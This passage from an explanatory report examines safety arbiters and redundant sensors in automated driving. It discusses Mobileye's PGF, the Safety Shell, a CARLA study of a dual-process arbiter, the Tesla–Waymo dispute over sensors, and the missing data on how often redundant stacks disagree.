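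The company has also used independence to argue for less testing. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, calculated that three roughly independent subsystems need about 100,000 tests each, instead of a billion tests of the whole system. If each fails independently once in 100,000 cases, at least two fail together about three times in ten billion. But testing each subsystem separately can't show whether they fail together. If a shared cause made them fail together once in 100 million cases, the system would fail ten times as often as once in a billion, yet 100,000 tests would have only a 0.1% chance of including such a case.

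PGF doesn't require any of its three parts to be learned or rule-based. Mobileye's software includes a network that outputs control commands directly. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz consider this acceptable for a redundant component with a fairly short time between failures. They don't trust such a network to drive by itself, partly because it learns what drivers commonly do, such as rolling through stop signs, rather than what is correct.

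Other carmakers use related schemes. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a car that calculates a safety constraint from each sensor channel and switches to a safe fallback path if it violates two or more of these constraints. Requiring two violations protects against both missed objects and emergency stops for objects that aren't there. The paper compares the architecture of BMW's Personal Pilot L3 to PGF.

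### Tests of arbiters in simulation

Most published figures for arbiters of this kind come from simulation. *SafetyNet* (2021) added a rule-based fallback layer to a learned planner. The layer replaced the learned path if, for example, that path left the drivable surface, touched another road user's predicted position or required impossible steering. Adding the layer reduced collisions by 95%, close calls by 40% and uncomfortable braking by 92%, but increased passive behaviour, such as driving too hesitantly, by 29.5%.

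*The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) surveys the available designs. It cites an analysis of disengagements in which only 14% came from faults, such as a broken component, and 69% came from functional insufficiencies. Functional insufficiencies are design limits that show up in particular circumstances, as when a detector fails to recognise a half-hidden pedestrian. A second channel helps against them only if it perceives and plans differently from the first.

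Channels also disagree when nothing is wrong. Some designs directly compare how the two channels perceive the road, which can reveal a perception error before it leads to a dangerous path. Hanselaar and colleagues object that many insignificant differences would then stop the car, and stopping in the fast lane of a motorway isn't safe. They treat these unnecessary stops as a loss of availability, the car's ability to continue its journey under automated control.

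Their own design, the Safety Shell, has several driving channels that check one another and an arbiter that chooses among them. The arbiter switches control when a path's risk score passes a threshold, so a difference in perception matters only if it makes a path look dangerous. In numerical case studies, the Safety Shell was at least as safe as the alternatives and kept automated driving available more of the time.

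In October 2026, Janssen, Braat and colleagues, including researchers from the same Dutch institute, applied a similar threshold to a neural network. In *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, they paired the end-to-end network TransFuser++ with a model-predictive planner. They call this a dual-process design, after the psychological theory that people have a fast, intuitive way of thinking and a slower, deliberate one.

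The network proposes a path of ten points. The arbiter predicts where the car and other road users will be along that path. For each moment, it adds up the risk from nearby objects, lane markings, intersections and the edge of the road. If any total exceeds 0.7, the planner takes over and looks for a path with less risk.

Traffic rules set the size of these risks. An intersection adds nothing to the risk if the car has the right of way and up to 4 if it doesn't. The car loses its right of way once an approaching ambulance is within 20 metres of the intersection or due to enter it within 10 seconds. Driving in would then exceed the threshold even if the two vehicles' paths didn't yet cross.

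Janssen and colleagues tested the system in the driving simulator CARLA, with another vehicle running a red light. They combined four starting distances, five speeds, four intersections and two vehicles (a car and an ambulance), for 160 scenarios. They also tested a newer network, TFv6, without an arbiter.

| Scenarios with | TransFuser++ alone | TransFuser++ with arbiter and planner | TFv6 alone |
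|---|---|---|---|
| A collision with another vehicle | 48 | 5 | 8 |
| A collision with the road layout, such as a fence | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Either kind of collision | 48 | 12 | 8 |

The paper's headline reduction of 89% counts only collisions with vehicles. The reduction is 75% when collisions with trees and fences are included. All seven new collisions happened in one type of scenario, where the planner steered away from the other vehicle but commanded a sharper turn than the car could make. A fallback can therefore cause accidents even when the arbiter correctly rejects the network's output.

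TFv6, a better network with no arbiter, had fewer collisions overall than the system with the arbiter (8 versus 12), although that difference could easily be due to chance. The obvious next test would be to give TFv6 the same arbiter.

The simulator also gave the arbiter the true speed and lane of other vehicles and identified emergency vehicles, all of which a real car would have to work out itself. Part of the improvement may therefore come from better information rather than from arbitration. The software ran slower than real time. Since every scenario was designed to be dangerous, the results don't show how often the arbiter would interrupt ordinary driving.

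Like PGF, this arbiter never compares two paths. The planner takes over only after the arbiter rejects the network's path. Janssen and colleagues prefer to score the path itself because unfamiliarity and uncertainty are only indirect signs of danger.

### The dispute over conflicting sensors

Some engineers doubt that checking one system against another is worthwhile. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that when radar and cameras disagree, it is unclear which to believe. He prefers to rely on the cameras, which he considers more precise, and Tesla began building cars without radar in 2021.

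He is right that a conflict between sensors, like one between two controllers, doesn't by itself show which side has failed. But one can estimate which sensor is more likely to be right.

Suppose a car checks the road ahead a million times, and an obstacle is present in 100 of those checks. The camera misses one of the 100, and the radar detects it. The radar also reports a false obstacle in one of every 1,000 clear checks, or about 1,000 times. When only the radar reports an obstacle, the camera is right about 1,000 times out of 1,001. Braking each time would be intolerable, and dangerous if other cars are close behind. Musk's conclusion is reasonable for such a radar.

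If a better sensor reports only one false obstacle per million clear checks, an obstacle it reports is as likely to be real as false, and a car should certainly brake. Adding a lidar with the same false-alarm rate as the original radar has a similar effect if their errors are independent, because both would report the same false obstacle only about once in a million checks. The dispute is therefore about how good the additional sensors are and how independently they fail. Removing the radar ends the conflict, but the camera still misses its one obstacle.

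Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, takes the opposite position. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls several types of sensor indispensable. Cameras read signs and traffic light colours, lidar measures shapes in three dimensions, and radar measures speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. A second sensor therefore often provides information that the first can't, which Musk's question leaves out.

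Waymo's evidence is its record of more than 200 million miles without a human driver. This shows that cars with all three sensors can operate at that scale, but not that they need all three, because the record includes no comparison with otherwise identical camera-only cars. Waymo also has commercial reasons to defend its more expensive hardware, as Tesla does to defend its cheaper hardware.

Mobileye agrees with Waymo about using several sensors but warns about how to combine them. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz describe a small artificial problem in which two signals are easy to interpret and a third, which stands for the camera, is hard. Each signal is wrong independently at a rate ε. A system that learns each signal separately and takes a majority vote easily reaches an error of about ε². A single network trained on all the signals at once learns the easy ones, then stops improving for about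 1/ε times as long as it would take to learn the hard signal alone, which is a thousand times as long when ε = 0.001. Their theorem concerns a problem with five inputs, each plus or minus one, so it is only suggestive about real driving networks.

Ali Kani, who runs NVIDIA's automotive business, told Quartz that a Level 4 car, which drives without supervision, needs redundant sensors, including lidar, and more computing power than the current system. A supervised car can use fewer sensors and less computing power because the driver may notice what the camera missed.

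### Missing disagreement rates and what star ratings measure

None of these companies appears to have published how often its systems disagree on the road. For the CLA, the useful figures would be how often the two stacks propose clearly different paths, how often the arbiter selects the classical stack's path, and how often that is the better choice. NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz could collect the first two automatically, since both stacks run while the car drives.

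Waymo describes an independent layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and intervenes if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. The layer uses AI, including reinforcement learning, so it isn't a purely rule-based reference. Waymo's description doesn't include a rejection rate, so outsiders can't tell how often the layer intervenes or how many of the paths it rejects were safe.

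Safety ratings don't fill this gap. The CLA received five stars from Euro NCAP, the European car safety assessment programme, and daily.dev's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* reports that it was the programme's best performer of 2025. James attributes the score partly to the car's active safety features, which help avoid accidents or make them less severe. The rest of such a rating reflects things like how well the body protects passengers in a crash, which doesn't depend on driving software.

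The rating is still some evidence about the classical software. Halos includes the active safety software, such as automatic emergency braking, and a reference that brakes reliably for cars and pedestrians is a better fallback. But NVIDIA lists collision avoidance as a feature separate from point-to-point driving, and a car can score well in an emergency braking test without its software choosing between two planned paths. The CLA also had its five stars by January 2026, when James expected its point-to-point driving to reach US roads by the end of that year.

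To test the arbiter, an assessor would have to create situations in which the stacks choose different paths, then record which path the car follows. A faded lane marking beside a fresh but misleading one might make the stacks disagree. The assessor would also need access to both proposed paths, because correct driving alone doesn't show whether the arbiter chose well or both stacks were right.
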